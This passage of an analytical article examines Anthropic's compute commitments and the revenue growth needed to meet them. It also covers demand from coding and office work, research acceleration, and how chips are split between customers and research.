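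Anthropic could survive on revenue of less than $181 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times its compute costs, which was enough to cover all its operating costs, apart from the donation charge, and leave a profit of 8%. Excluding that charge, costs other than compute were a third of revenue, or $23 billion a year.

| What revenue must cover | Average revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
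| The commitments only | $105 billion |
| Other operating costs too, if they stay at $23 billion | $128 billion |
| Other operating costs too, if they stay at a third of revenue | $158 billion |
| The same, plus a profit of 8% | $181 billion |

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute cost has risen sharply. According to Huxiu, compute cost Anthropic more than ten times its revenue in 2023 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was about 2.1 times compute cost. If Anthropic kept that ratio, the same commitments would correspond to revenue of $221 billion, so the $181 billion is the revenue that would preserve a particular margin, not a minimum.

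The calculation also assumes that the commitments equal Anthropic's total compute costs. Anthropic will probably buy more. Mowshowitz expects it to need additional capacity, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing alone. But it may also be able to get out of some commitments. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of them, according to a Reuters report cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). About 80% of that sum was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. If the same share of the current commitments were binding and Anthropic dropped the rest, it would need $145 billion of revenue a year to keep the ratio at 1.72.

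If revenue started at $68 billion a year and grew at a steady rate, it would have to grow by 50% a year, or about 11% a quarter, to average $181 billion. By the end of 2030 it would be running at about $380 billion a year. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so its growth could slow a great deal and still be enough.

The first year would be difficult even at that pace. With growth of 50%, Anthropic's revenue would be about $84 billion in the 12 months to the end of September 2027, but it owes $69.8 billion by then. The remaining $14 billion would be $9 billion less than its other costs of $23 billion. That shortfall is small compared with the more than $130 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic had in June, so the danger is several years of weak growth rather than one.

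Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. By the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the year to September 2027. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which reduces its risk but also its price per token.

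Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must order computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he described planning for growth near the 10th percentile, a scenario that the company expects to beat nine times out of ten. That policy would be cautious if the forecasts were accurate, but the market is too new for any company to know how often such forecasts fail. Amodei was speaking in December 2025, before Anthropic signed many of its present contracts.

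MarketWatch reports that a PitchBook analyst valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion and thought the value could fall to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That 11% fall seems too small to represent a serious failure. Spending $600 billion by the end of 2030 would average about $141 billion a year, twice Anthropic's present revenue, so the analyst must have assumed that revenue would still grow substantially even in this less favourable case.

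### Could coding supply it?

Companies spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month on Claude Code. The table shows how many developers Anthropic would need if the whole $181 billion had to come from coding.

| Spending per developer per month | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| $150 | 101 million |
| $250 | 60 million |
| $600 | 25 million |
| $1,500 | 10 million |

The world has roughly 30 million professional developers, though estimates vary. If Anthropic served 40% of them, or 12 million, at $250 a month each, it would receive $36 billion a year, a fifth of what it needs. To receive the full amount, it would need each of them to spend about $1,260 a month, or $15,000 a year.

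For a developer who costs an employer $200,000 a year, a bill of $15,000 would be worth paying if the assistant made the work 7.5% more valuable. The best-supported estimate of the average gain is about 10%, so the assistant could be worth that much. But most of the world's developers cost much less. If a developer costs $60,000, the same bill requires a gain of 25%.

At $250 a month per developer, ordinary company use of Claude Code would produce Anthropic's present revenue of $68 billion a year only if 23 million developers used it, three quarters of the assumed world total. Much of the revenue must therefore come from unusually heavy users, companies that build Claude into their own products, or work other than coding.

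Office workers are a much larger market, but each brings in less revenue. Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. If coding supplied $36 billion, Anthropic would need at least 161 million such users to supply the other $145 billion. If employers spent $250 a month on each of them, as companies now do on a developer, 48 million would be enough.

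This market seems to be growing. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, as a preview in January 2026, and Rijo reports that it spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. But Anthropic had far more customers to offer it to than when Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so the faster start doesn't prove that Cowork is more useful or will earn as much.

### Saturation or further growth?

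Williams thinks the biggest open question in Anthropic's accounts is why revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. If most companies that want coding agents now have them, growth could keep slowing. PitchBook warned in an analyst note in June that Anthropic's revenue would suffer if companies' demand for coding stopped growing or split among specialised tools before other products could take its place.

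Falling prices make the test harder. Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40%. If that happened every year, customers would have to run 2.5 times as many tasks as the year before for revenue to grow by 50% a year. For lower prices alone to cause this increase, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about −1.8. The short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably much weaker, so most of the growth would have to come from new users and from work that earlier models couldn't do.

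Optimists point out how little companies spend on AI. Half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Fried also quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who says businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic would need revenue equal to 12% of that.

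These figures show that customers could afford to spend more, but not that they would want to, since many useful things take up only a small part of a company's budget. The slower growth in the third quarter is also weak evidence of saturation. It may instead reflect the unpopular models of the time or a summer drop in AI use, which Mowshowitz says some people have claimed. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

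Growth of 11% a quarter seems attainable for a while, since Anthropic has recently grown much faster. Whether that pace can last until the end of 2030 is much less certain, and depends more on office work and new kinds of products than on developers. A buyer of Anthropic's shares is therefore betting mainly on uses of AI for which the coding studies provide little evidence.

### Reasons to invest that sales margins leave out

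A model maker may accept low margins on coding to win customers. Suppose it loses $50 a month on each developer's personal subscription for six months, or $300 per developer. If one in five then persuades an employer to pay for metered use that earns the maker $100 a month for two years, the average return is $480 per subscriber, against the $300 lost. The strategy works only if customers stay. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer.

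The company may also learn from how developers use its product, as xAI reportedly did from Cursor's data. Even where contracts forbid training on customers' work, the company can still see which products people buy and how much they use them.

Coding agents can also speed up the model maker's own research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and its agents make that research 20% more productive. Without them, it would have to spend another $2 billion to get the same result. At an operating margin of 8%, it would need $25 billion of sales to earn that $2 billion. Yet the company records the agents' computing as a research cost and reports no revenue from it. A coding agent could therefore be a good investment for its maker even if it earned nothing from customers.

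PitchBook reports that Anthropic puts more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers produce eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. On METR's assumption that half of the work is coding, this would raise total output at most 2.83-fold. Research could speed up by even less, because experiments also need chips and time to run.

Anthropic expects the effect to grow. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it must take as its models become more capable. The warning is a forecast based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, but the company is legally responsible for it.

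Further acceleration could lead to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people directing each step. According to Fortune, Anthropic said in June that this had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the company's core business plan. If he is right, sales of coding assistants partly serve to fund the research.

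The value of faster research to one company depends on whether its rivals speed up too, and OpenAI and Google also have coding agents. If all three do research 20% faster, none gains a lead over the others. Users would still get better models sooner, but everyone would have less time to prepare for the dangers of those models.

### The same chips for customers and research

A model maker with too few chips has to choose between selling tokens and doing research. Anthropic can move its work fairly freely among chips from different companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software, built over several years, that assigns each job to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD.

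Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2.50 and produces tokens that sell for $10. The sale brings in $7.50 more than the chip costs, but if the company's researchers could use the same hour for work worth $12, the company would be $2 better off giving the hour to them. It should then raise prices or limit customers' use until every hour it sells brings in at least $12. During a shortage, the price of tokens therefore depends on the chips' value in research as well as their rental cost.

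More efficient models don't necessarily leave more chips for research. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research, and then cuts the computing needed for each task by 40%.

| Change in customers' tasks | Chips for customers | Chips for research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 64 |
| +67% | 60 | 40 |
| +150% | 90 | 10 |

The last row assumes that tasks grow 2.5-fold in a year, the annual growth Anthropic would need if its prices fell by 40%. Serving all that demand with the same chips would force the company to cut its research by three quarters. Rapid sales growth can therefore slow research until new chips arrive, although the revenue helps to pay for them.

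A fall in sales could speed up Anthropic's research for a while, even as its finances got worse. The company owes much of its computing bill whether or not customers use the capacity, so it could use idle chips for research at little extra cost. If sales stayed low, however, it would eventually run out of money for both research and serving customers.

Scarce chips also affect which models a company releases. A larger model usually needs more computing per token, so its maker may charge more for it, limit access or keep it for its own researchers. Keeping it private also stops competitors from copying it through distillation. But a private model brings in no revenue directly, and Anthropic, which owes about $70 billion within a year, can't easily hold back its best products while rivals sell theirs. This pushes it to release models earlier and more widely, even when waiting would be safer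 or better for its researchers.

Anthropic doesn't fully control its supply of chips either. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, allows either side to leave with 90 days' notice. To depend less on such suppliers, Anthropic has begun to lease computing in data centres that partners will run for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

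The shortage may soon ease. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is 77% more than Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute in the third quarter, and capacity under long contracts costs less than short-term capacity. If demand grows more slowly than this supply, Anthropic will have reason to cut prices to keep more of its chips in use and to use any spare chips for research. Developers would then pay less for each task and new models could arrive faster, but investors would earn less than they had expected.
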